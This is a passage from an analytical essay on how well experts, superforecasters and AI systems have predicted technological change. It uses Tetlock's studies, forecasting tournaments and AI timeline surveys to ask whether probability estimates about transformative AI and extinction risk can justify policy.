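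ρ = p(1 − p)(a − b)² / (q(1 − q)) = 0.25 × 0.7² / (0.45 × 0.55) ≈ 0.5

The 20 predictions are therefore worth about as much as 2 independent ones. Another hundred based on the same premise would barely help.

Some predictions about space from mid-century writers and their successors required only a few rockets to reach orbit or beyond. Others required launches cheap enough to carry large numbers of people or heavy machinery.

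| Prediction | Due | Needs cheap launches? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmanned craft make the first surveys of the planets (Clarke, 1950) | 2000 | No | Right |
| Only unmanned ships have landed on Mars (Asimov, 1964) | 2014 | No | Right |
| Satellites broadcast directly to homes (Kahn and Wiener, 1967) | 2000 | No | Right |
| Travel to other planets for paying customers (Heinlein, 1952) | 2000 | Yes | Wrong |
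| Many colonies in space (Gerard O'Neill, 1981) | 2010 | Yes | Wrong |
| A mine on the Moon (Asimov, 1983) | 2019 | Yes | Wrong |
| Space medicine is the most elite training for doctors (Clarke, 1986) | 2019 | Yes | Wrong |

Reviewers chose these examples for publication, and they are not a random sample, so the perfect split overstates how well the premise sorts the predictions. But the premise clearly mattered, because a broadcasting satellite can earn back the cost of an expensive launch, while a colony would need thousands of launches. The physicist O'Neill stated the premise openly. Luu quotes him as expecting a fleet of reusable vehicles from the 1990s to be able to carry "several hundred million people per year" into space and back, and the colonies could not be built without those vehicles.

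The grade for a prediction can depend on how its wording is read. Heinlein's list, reprinted in Gizmodo's *Robert Heinlein's predictions for the Year 2000 (from 1952)*, opens by saying that interplanetary travel is waiting at your front door, cash on delivery: "It's yours when you pay for it." Arb read this as a prediction of commercial travel and marked it wrong. It could also mean that the technology would be ready if someone paid for it, which nobody has. Overall, Heinlein got only 1 of his 17 clearly graded difficult predictions right. Karnofsky describes a lot of his predictions as outlandish claims about space travel, so the 16 misses may amount to only a handful of separate mistakes.

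The premise seemed plausible at the time. Science fiction writers had correctly predicted spaceflight when, according to SF Encyclopedia, respectable scientists regularly argued that it was impossible. The trend in record speeds also seemed to support the premise. In 1970 the futurist Alvin Toffler invited readers to extend that trend, which ran from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 800 in 1958 and 18,000 in orbit.

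Asimov's predictions about computers succeeded together because they all depended on computers becoming cheap. In a 1983 newspaper article about life in 2019, he wrote about both computers and space. The World Economic Forum's *In 1983, Isaac Asimov predicted the world of 2019* (2019) credits him with foreseeing that computers would enter the home, become impossible to live without and replace routine clerical work. He also predicted a mine on the Moon, and Klement (2019), in *Isaac Asimov's Predictions for 2019*, calls his space forecasts "hopelessly off the mark". Those forecasts depended on cheap rockets, which had not arrived by 2019.

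The larger studies fit this pattern too. Albright found that about 80 percent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communications were right, but less than about half were right in every other field. In Kott and Perconti's study, forecasts about sensors, networks and command systems averaged 0.87, while forecasts about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright's explanation is that computing was already becoming steadily cheaper and more powerful in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. If so, dozens of correct forecasts about computing are mostly evidence that one trend continued.

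Kurzweil relied on the same trend and still did badly, because he also assumed that growth would accelerate in almost everything. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year per year and that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year per year. According to Luu, the actual increase was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with no sign of acceleration.

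Forecasters of advanced AI can cite the good record of past computing forecasts when they extend a measured trend, such as the growth of METR's time horizon. That record gives much less support to the prediction that AI research will start to accelerate itself, because this would be a break in the trend and the past successes came from trends that continued.

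## How accurate experts and skilled forecasters have been

Few of the old futurists stated probabilities. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists in world politics for probabilities and later compared them with what happened. People often cite his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) as proof that experts predict no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues point out in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that both the specialists in the book and well-informed people from other fields did better than chance. The specialists struggled to beat the other group, or a simple rule that projected past frequencies forward, such as how often leaders lose office. Both groups became less accurate as they looked further ahead, at a rate that varied with the region and the subject. The book's questions mostly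 covered one to five years, so citing it to show that a 20-year forecast of AI must be worthless goes well beyond the evidence.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Tetlock also asked small groups a few longer-range questions in 1988 and 1997, and by 2022 he could score the last of the 25-year forecasts. He had chosen things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. In both years he asked which of about twenty countries would officially declare that they had nuclear weapons, backed by at least one test. In 1997 he also asked which national borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. The 1988 group had 13 people, including 4 specialists in nuclear proliferation. The 1997 group had 34, including 11 specialists in nuclear proliferation and 9 in border disputes.

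These are the average probabilities they gave for the 25-year period:

| | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that declared nuclear weapons | 72% | 52% |
| Countries that did not | 9% | 13% |
| Borders that changed | 37% | 41% |
| Borders that did not | 14% | 14% |

The specialists were clearly better on nuclear weapons, with an average Brier score of 0.05 over 25 years, compared with 0.08 for the others. Giving every country the actual base rate would have scored 0.10, although nobody could have known that rate in advance. Across all periods, when the specialists put a country's chance above 50 percent, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the others, so they were not simply expecting the worst everywhere. On borders, both groups scored 0.15, only slightly better than the base rate's 0.17.

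In their follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues adopt the political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation that expertise helps most when events have regular causes that a specialist can learn but an outsider would miss. To build a nuclear weapon, a country needs certain materials, engineers and a government that wants one, and specialists knew which countries had all three. Borders change for too many local reasons for anyone to be an expert on all of them.

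Analysts can measure the chips, electricity and money that go into training an AI model, much as they can count the centrifuges in a nuclear program. But nuclear proliferation specialists in 1997 knew what a bomb required because several countries had already built one. Nobody has built an AI that does most cognitive work, so AI experts can't check a list of requirements against a past success.

The proliferation specialists also handled time more consistently than the others. If an event has a 20 percent chance in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is

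1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ ≈ 67 percent

Most people who started with a chance of 10 percent or more raised it too little for the longer periods, and the specialists came closest to this formula. The same check works on AI forecasts. Someone who gives the premise a 10 percent chance by 2031 and 15 percent by 2051 has assumed that it becomes much less likely after 2031, because a constant yearly risk would give 41 percent by 2051. There may be a good reason for that assumption, such as a shortage of chips or money, but the forecaster should state it.

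Tetlock and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept. It had at most 15 proliferation specialists, who spent about a minute on each country, and it covered a fairly calm period. It still refutes the claim that nobody can forecast anything 25 years ahead. The result for borders shows that in some subjects even specialists lack this skill.

### How one event could reverse the ranking

To see how much the ranking depended on luck, Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts against alternative histories. When they counted Iran as a nuclear power, the specialists' lead grew slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, because they had given Iran a somewhat higher chance than the others had. When they also counted Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya as nuclear powers, everyone did much worse and the lead shrank to 0.36. In the follow-up they wrote that such a chain reaction would quickly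 eliminate the lead, but their own test doesn't support so strong a claim.

Nuclear war was the only topic on which the ranking reversed. In 1997, the proliferation specialists gave a 5 percent chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13 percent. Nobody did, and over the 10- and 25-year periods together the specialists scored 0.01 and the others 0.06, where lower is better. If a war had broken out before 2007, the scores would have been 0.85 and 0.73. The specialists would then have been the worse forecasters of the most important event on the list, even though their knowledge and reasoning would have been the same.

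The 1997 questionnaire also asked whether world politics was entering a new era in which the old contest for power would matter less. This is the closest the study came to measuring belief in a regime change. People who believed it gave higher odds of nuclear war at every horizon from 10 to 100 years, which surprised the researchers. No nuclear weapon was used in war between 1997 and 2022, so those higher odds will have lowered their scores. But Tetlock and colleagues report no correlation between this belief and accuracy, and the group had only 34 people, so it would be unfair to conclude that people who expect new eras are generally bad forecasters.

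### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, later ran a much larger exercise on threats to humanity, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions ranging from the price of hydrogen to the chance of human extinction by 2100. Hadshar describes a four-stage process over four months that rewarded participants for persuading others as well as for being right.

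By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
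| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The results badly surprised both the experts and the superforecasters. The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, which counts in their favour. But all four outcomes came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence for the experts' judgement than to four.

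The experts and the superforecasters both overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts also expected faster progress in AI than the superforecasters did, and there they were closer to the truth. Because they were less accurate on climate, the AI results don't show that experts are better judges of technology in general.

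Across all 38 questions, the groups were almost equally accurate, with no statistically significant difference between the best and the worst. Both easily beat a sample of the educated public. Individually, though, they did not beat two very simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it did not beat the trend rule either.

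The institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Simple rules do well on such questions. A no-change rule would have missed every AI result in the table, because it predicts that test scores will stay the same. A planner who adopted it for its good average would be wrong whenever something new happened.

The tournament's designers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose views of the distant future to trust. They found no link between the two, as the most and least accurate participants had much the same range of views about the risks to 2100. The analysis could easily have missed a modest link, because there were only 38 questions and participants differed so little in skill. For now, though, a good record in this tournament is almost no help in judging whose long-range estimates are right.

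### Forecasts of AI since 2025

A different crowd did much better on AI benchmarks. At the start of 2025, 421 people recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media forecast where AI would be by the end of the year. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI, a research group, compared their median forecasts with what happened:

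| Measure | At the start | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
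| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for mathematics and machine learning research were almost exactly right. The mathematics forecast was a little easier than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24 percent when some people answered the survey. The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half, partly because the survey supplied an old starting figure. Even tripling the correct figure, about $6.4 billion, would have given only $19 billion. The enthusiasts who responded also expected the public to worry about technology far more than it did.

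People who expected advanced AI by 2030 were no more accurate in their near-term forecasts than people who expected it later. This may be because, as Epoch AI points out, two people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about how closely those scores relate to AI's ability to replace human workers. If so, even a year of excellent benchmark forecasts can't show which of them is right about the premise.

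The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel was meant to track expert opinion on AI over time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel began with 339 experts, most of whom predicted much slower progress than AI companies did when warning of imminent superintelligence. The panel also includes about 60 superforecasters. The institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that they earned that title in geopolitical tournaments, so their record is mainly in a subject other than AI.

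The panel's short-range forecasts for AI have often been overtaken quickly. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14 percent of the hard problems on a programming test, LiveCodeBench Pro, in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The experts were too pessimistic, but by less than these percentages suggest. According to a comment on the page, the test had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had solved three different ones between them.

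Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours while the survey was still open. Naam's estimate for September, based on other benchmarks, was nearly eight times the experts' forecast.

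The panel's forecasts have changed, and the superforecasters' have changed most. Participants rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expect. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters had been more cautious about AI than the experts.

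The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all mental work for at most five times the cost. The experts' median date for AGI was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. Both dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median member of each group gave that an 80 percent chance. The median expert's range was very wide, with a 25 percent chance of arrival by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065.

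Other surveys show how easily such distant dates can change. AI Impacts has repeatedly asked AI researchers when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers gave this an even chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in 2022 and by 2047 in 2023. They were also asked when machines could fully automate every *occupation*, and gave that an even chance by 2164 in 2022 and by 2116 in 2023. If machines can do every task more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job. Yet the two 2023 answers were 69 years apart, so a pension fund could justify very different plans depending on which one it quoted.

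Todd scored eighteen months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while experts did somewhat better. He suggests that readers would have done quite well by taking what company leaders expected within six months and assuming it would take six to eighteen months. This rule is worth considering for forecasts of the next year or so. But anyone who always predicts fast progress will look accurate when progress is fast, so these eighteen months can't show whether company leaders would notice a slowdown.

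### The Riemann hypothesis

In August and September 2025, the panel also forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median probabilities as 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the prize problems, in November 2026, before the earliest of these dates.

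The 10 percent forecast therefore has a Brier score of 0.81. A single miss is weak evidence, but this one carries more weight because the forecasts for the olympiad, the programming test and the time horizon missed in the same direction. The median also doesn't show how widely the experts disagreed. A quarter of them gave at least a 50 percent chance by 2030, while another quarter gave 10 percent or less.

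The reasons people gave are more informative than the score. Optimists pointed out that mathematicians can check a proof, that AI had just won gold at the olympiad, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive had said a solution was close. He was talking about a fluid-flow problem, so his remark was not evidence that the Riemann hypothesis was close to being solved. The optimists' general argument about checkable work has held up much better.

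Sceptics replied that olympiad problems take gifted teenagers an afternoon and use known techniques, whereas a prize problem can take a career. Many thought that current AI could not produce the new concepts required. Others used the base rate, since mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. That was a sensible starting point, but it measured how quickly people solve these problems without such AI, and the question was whether AI would change that rate. Some sceptics also cited the two-year wait before the prize can be awarded, which has no bearing on whether AI helped with the proof.

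Small differences in wording matter here too. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast among its 17 forecasters was December 2035. An AI-assisted proof in 2026 does not by itself show that they were wrong, because they were predicting something harder.

Forecasts made closer to the date were not much better. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of these problems that year. Scott Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* and is not a neutral source, but the other evidence fits his broader complaint that methods that work well elsewhere have repeatedly underestimated AI.

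### When AI makes the forecasts

AI systems have also become good at forecasting, which gives governments another source of probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a test called ForecastBench, where half of the questions concern data series such as share prices and half come from prediction markets and similar websites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that it could no longer distinguish the accuracy of several AI systems from that of superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked slightly above the superforecasters on the market questions.

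The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. But a newer contest had a similar result. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the website Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The AI team trailed by 20 points per question in spring 2025. By summer 2026 it trailed by 0.26 points, a gap indistinguishable from a tie, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI.

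de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had argued a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters, and now thinks it comes close. He works with an AI forecasting company, so he has some interest in the new view. Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, has the opposite interest. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), it recommends using superforecasters and AI together.

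A more damaging objection is that everyone who takes the test, human or machine, sees the market's price for each event in the market questions. A price of 36 cents for a one-dollar bet implies a chance of about 36 percent. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked whether the forecasters improved on that price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which was needed because a couple of entries out of so many would look better than the market by luck alone.

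Dominus's test is slightly harsher than it sounds because it uses the market price on the day the forecasts were due, while the price on the question sheet was ten days older. Using the older price is more lenient, but three quarters of the entries on the public leaderboard still did no better than copying it. Two notable exceptions, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, beat the market if tested on their own, which Dominus considers fair because other people had singled them out beforehand. It remains possible that the best forecasters know something the market doesn't, but there is little evidence for it.

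Dominus also measured how much the market price helps. ForecastBench gives its own basic AI models the same questions with and without the price, and reports the results on an index where always answering 50 percent scores 50. The models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, so they had almost no skill of their own on these questions. Better systems can search for news and probably depend on the price less, but the result is still a reason for caution about asking an AI about 2035, because the premise has no well-informed market price for a system to rely on.

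Stories of large winnings suggest the opposite. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), the founder of one forecasting company says that its AI turned $35 into $2 million on a betting market in seven months. If that is true, the system must have beaten market prices many times. However, founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it at conferences.

Policy questions also differ in that most call for conditional forecasts. Alexander reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested it about a year before he wrote. The experts he spoke to thought AI had since improved but was still behind the best human forecasters.

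### What a good record says about the premise

A forecaster's record of accuracy on ordinary questions is very useful when the next question is also ordinary. If a superforecaster and a chief executive disagree about whether electricity prices will rise next year, a planner should listen to the superforecaster. The record is much less useful for a premise with no precedent, partly because of how forecasts are scored.

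Suppose that one forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.10 on 100 ordinary questions and another has 0.12. The better one gives the premise a 2 percent chance and the other gives it 30 percent. (These numbers are invented.) If the premise then comes true, their scores on that question are 0.96 and 0.49. Over all 101 questions, their averages are

(100 × 0.10 + 0.96) / 101 ≈ 0.109

(100 × 0.12 + 0.49) / 101 ≈ 0.124

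The forecaster who all but ruled out the premise still has the better record. But that record is an average that counts every question equally, and some questions matter more to a government than others. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for rare disasters because it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Here the penalty would be 3.9 points for the first forecaster and 1.2 for the second. This score gives forecasters a better incentive, but nobody can calculate it until the event happens or the deadline passes.

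Good forecasters also score well largely by staying close to base rates and trends, which is right most of the time. This habit kept the proliferation specialists from expecting every country that could build a nuclear bomb to do so. The same kind of caution was a mistake when superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning olympiad gold. If such people give the premise a low estimate, a planner can't tell from their past scores whether it reflects real insight into AI or is what they would say about any large change.

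The panel's forecasts of AI benchmark scores have mostly been too low, so a planner who uses the next ones should adjust them upward, at least until the errors start to fall on both sides. This correction applies only to what AI can do in a test. Forecasters in the same tournament overestimated progress in climate technology, and the enthusiasts of 2025 overestimated public concern about AI, so there is no general rule that experts underestimate change. The low benchmark forecasts are also a reason to suspect that the panel's date of 2050 for AGI is too late, but they can't be used to work out by how much, because mispredicting next year's test scores is a different mistake from misjudging how far AI with those scores is from being able to do most people's jobs.

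## Whether a probability without a track record can justify policy

If past accuracy can't show whose estimate of the premise to trust, a government may be wrong to act on such estimates at all. Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, argued this in 2024 about a narrower claim, that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they object to governments using estimates of that risk, but not to forecasters making them or companies relying on them.

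### The argument

Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on what a government owes its citizens. Someone who offers odds on a horse race does not need to give reasons, because nobody has to take the bet. But a government that restricts the open release of AI models harms people who would benefit from them, and Narayanan and Kapoor hold that it should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Officials therefore have to explain the probability behind the policy, and they can only get that explanation from the forecaster.

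A forecaster could try to estimate the probability from past cases. Car insurers do this, and their estimates might vary by 20 percent depending on which past drivers they use. For extinction through AI, people have proposed using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as the past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these involved building a superintelligence or losing control of one.

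Theory can sometimes replace past cases, as it does in estimating the risk that an asteroid will wipe out humanity. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate how often large ones occur. Physics then gives a rough idea of how large an impact must be to ruin agriculture worldwide. AI forecasters have no comparable theory. Some estimate how much computing power AI needs by comparing it with the human brain, but these estimates depend on much shakier assumptions and don't address whether people would lose control of AI.

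That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They illustrate the problem with the 2022 tournament, whose participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' upper quartile is at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower quartile, although the two groups had spent months trying to persuade each other.

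Other sources are no more consistent. Dickens (2025), in *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk*, looked for a forecast he could adopt as is and didn't find one. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5 percent to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. They gave 10 percent to the same outcome happening because people failed to control AI, even though that is only one of the ways it could happen and so can't be more likely than the outcome overall.

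### Why scores don't help

To show that scoring can't settle the matter, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true figure. The other does the same but never goes below 1 percent, even for a one-in-a-million event. The exact forecaster is better, but the two differ on only about one question in a hundred. If ε is the floor of 0.01, the average gap between their scores is of the order of ε² under logarithmic scoring and ε³ under the Brier score. Luck moves the scores by far more. To be 95 percent sure that the exact forecaster comes out ahead, a judge would need roughly

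1/ε⁴ = 100 million questions under logarithmic scoring

1/ε⁶ = 1 trillion questions under the Brier score

These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, they would score the same wherever they agreed, and most of the luck would cancel out. By a rough calculation, about 100,000 questions would then be enough under either rule, or about 1,000 if every event had a true chance below 1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call systematic overestimation of rare risks "empirically undetectable". An insurer with thousands of rare claims could detect it. But nobody has 1,000 comparable catastrophes for scoring AI forecasters, so their conclusion still holds for extinction.

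Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the heavy penalty for confident mistakes under logarithmic scoring pushes estimates up. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the true risk is 2 percent or 0.01 percent. The forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 1 percent, which they think may be higher than what we would intuitively call the forecaster's belief. But the average is the right figure for a decision, since it is the overall chance of the event given what the forecaster knows.

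### What ignorance doesn't excuse

Defenders of stated probabilities reply that officials can't avoid estimating, because "negligible" and "not urgent" are estimates too, only vaguer. With numbers, people can also see when opinion moves. Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the Metaculus crowd's probability of an invasion before 2023 rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 70 percent on 11 February, while some commentators were still writing that Russia would not invade.

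This is a good argument for putting probabilities on wars, where forecasters can watch troops gather, but a weaker one for extinction estimates, because there is much less evidence that could change them. Numbers also don't guarantee clarity. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of catastrophe at only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that word for a figure about a thousand times lower. Still, without her number, the word "optimist" would have hidden this disagreement.

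A more serious objection is that not knowing the risk undermines confident reassurance as much as alarm. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to *increase* the risk, but they can't know that it is unnecessary without some estimate of the risk. They answer that whoever wants to restrict people's freedom bears the burden of proof, so they leave aside the ways forecasters might underestimate the risk. This is a respectable political principle, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small.

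Not acting is also a policy, and its expected harm can be large. Jones (2025) bases his analysis in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* on the value people place on avoiding a risk of death. At the value he uses, avoiding a 1 percent risk is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger falls within the next twenty years, spending 5 percent of GDP a year on reducing it could be justified, depending on how well the spending works.

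His calculation shows that even an improbable risk can justify spending, but the amount depends heavily on the disputed probability. If spending scales in proportion, the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent would justify up to about 1.9 percent of GDP a year, while a one-in-a-million risk would justify about $10 per person in total. None of these probabilities indicates how far the spending would *reduce* the risk. If the chance of catastrophe is 3 percent with or without a programme, the programme is worthless, and a forecaster who gives a single figure hasn't said whether it assumes the programme is in place.

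### Milder premises

Narayanan and Kapoor exempt forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects from their argument. They think such forecasts can be useful because the events are less rare and forecasters can build up a track record. They also accept a lower standard of proof for low-stakes measures such as preparing for economic disruption.

Mass automation falls between these cases. Economists have past waves of automation to study, models of how firms replace workers, and monthly employment figures to score predictions against. But the boldest versions of the premise, in which machines take over most cognitive work within a few years, have no close precedent in any country. Forecasters can also avoid the difficulty by choosing an easier question. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, Metaculus gave a 96 percent chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the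 figure but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams.

Their principle about reasons is most useful when applied to the policy rather than the premise. A ban on open models takes something from particular people and needs a justification they can examine. The flexible budget that von der Leyen wanted takes much less, so a rough forecast is enough. Large subsidies for data centres are closer to the ban than to the flexible budget, because taxpayers have to fund them whether or not they believe the forecast.

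### Three kinds of reference class, five answers

Suppose a planner wants the chance that, by the end of 2036, AI will be able to do virtually all cognitive work as cheaply as people. The planner could start with past economic transformations. If farming and industry are the only two in about 10,000 years, the chance of another in any given decade is

2 × 10 / 10,000 = 0.2 percent

But history may be better measured in economic growth than in years. With output doubling every 909 years under farming, as in Hanson's model, 10,000 years contain about 11 doublings, after which industry arrived. A world economy that grows by 3 percent a year completes about 0.43 of a doubling in a decade. One transformation every 11 doublings therefore gives

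0.43 / 11 ≈ 4 percent

so changing the clock has multiplied the answer by twenty.

Alternatively, the planner could treat such AI as one of many ambitious goals that scientists have set themselves. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, did this without using any detailed knowledge of AI. In one version of his model, researchers who began in 1956 had a 1 in 300 chance of success in their first year, and every failed year lowers the estimate for the next. After n failed years, the chance of success within the next m years is

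m / (300 + n + m − 1)

At the end of 2020, the field had gone 64 years without success and 16 years remained until the end of 2036, so the formula gave 16/379, the 4 percent chance by 2036 that Open Philanthropy published. At the end of 2026 it gives 10/379, or 2.6 percent. The estimate has fallen during six years of rapid progress because the formula counts only whether the field has reached its goal. Davidson preferred a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, which now gives 0.9 to 5.6 percent. He also tried counting researchers' work and computing power as attempts, and his central estimate for 2036 was about 8 percent.

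A third choice of reference class is announced deadlines. Several company heads and forecasters have named dates before 2036, and Fye and colleagues found that about 38 percent of technology forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded. A sceptic would narrow the class to dated predictions of human-level AI. Suppose that 20 of those (an invented number) have come due and all have failed. Laplace's rule of succession, a common rule for short records, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives the next prediction a 1/22 chance of success, or about 5 percent.

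| Reference class | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|
| Economic transformations, counted by year | 0.2% |
| Economic transformations, counted by doublings of output | 4% |
| Ambitious research goals | 2.6% |
| Technology forecasts up to ten years ahead | 38% |
| Dated predictions of human-level AI | 5% |

The events in these classes aren't quite the same, but that explains little of a nearly 200-fold spread. More evidence helps less than one might hope. In Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing evidence are

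new odds = old odds × P(evidence | premise) / P(evidence | no premise)

If the progress since 2020 is ten times as likely in a world where the premise comes true by 2036 as in one where it doesn't (the factor of ten is invented), the 0.2 percent probability rises to 2 percent and the 2.6 percent probability rises to 21 percent. The 38 percent would rise to 86 percent, but that update would count some evidence twice, because people who announced dates recently had already seen much of the progress.

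An honest planner would report several of these figures and explain why they prefer one. The research class deserves the most weight as a starting point because it at least concerns people deliberately trying to build something. The planner can then update on how the work has gone. None of the classes supports treating the chance as nearly certain or as one in a million.

### Who is making the estimate

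A planner can also use Bayes' rule to weigh forecasts from people who have something to gain. In an invented example, a planner gives the premise a 20 percent chance and then hears a chief executive say that it will come true soon. If the executive would say so with 90 percent probability when the premise is true and 60 percent when it is false, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5 and the probability rises to 27 percent. If the executive would say it in either case, the probability stays at 20 percent. The executive's profit motive does not by itself make the statement evidence against the premise.

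Executives also know things that outsiders don't, such as how unreleased models perform. It is sensible to give little weight to their dates and ask for the data behind them, preferably through outside evaluators like those METR sent to Anthropic. Actions deserve somewhat more weight than words. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), the economist Basil Halperin notes that people in San Francisco are staking tens of billions of dollars and their own careers on a coming transformation. This is good evidence that they believe it is coming, but they may still be wrong, since investors in earlier bubbles were often sincere too.

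The main problem with safety researchers' estimates is selection. People who think AI could be catastrophic are more likely to work on preventing it, and they then work with colleagues who agree. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a high estimate can become a sign of commitment to the cause. The forecaster Nuño Sempere, commenting on Dickens's essay, points out that people interested in such risks are also more likely to join the exercises that measure opinion about them.

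A hypothetical survey shows how much selective response can distort an average. Of 1,000 researchers, 100 put the risk at 20 percent and 900 put it at 1 percent, so the true average is 2.9 percent. If half of the worried researchers reply but only a tenth of the others do, the survey's average is 7.8 percent, while the median is still 1 percent. A planner should therefore ask who declined to answer, and look at the median as well as the average. However, the quality of an explanation of how people might lose control of an AI system doesn't depend on who gives it or who answered the survey.

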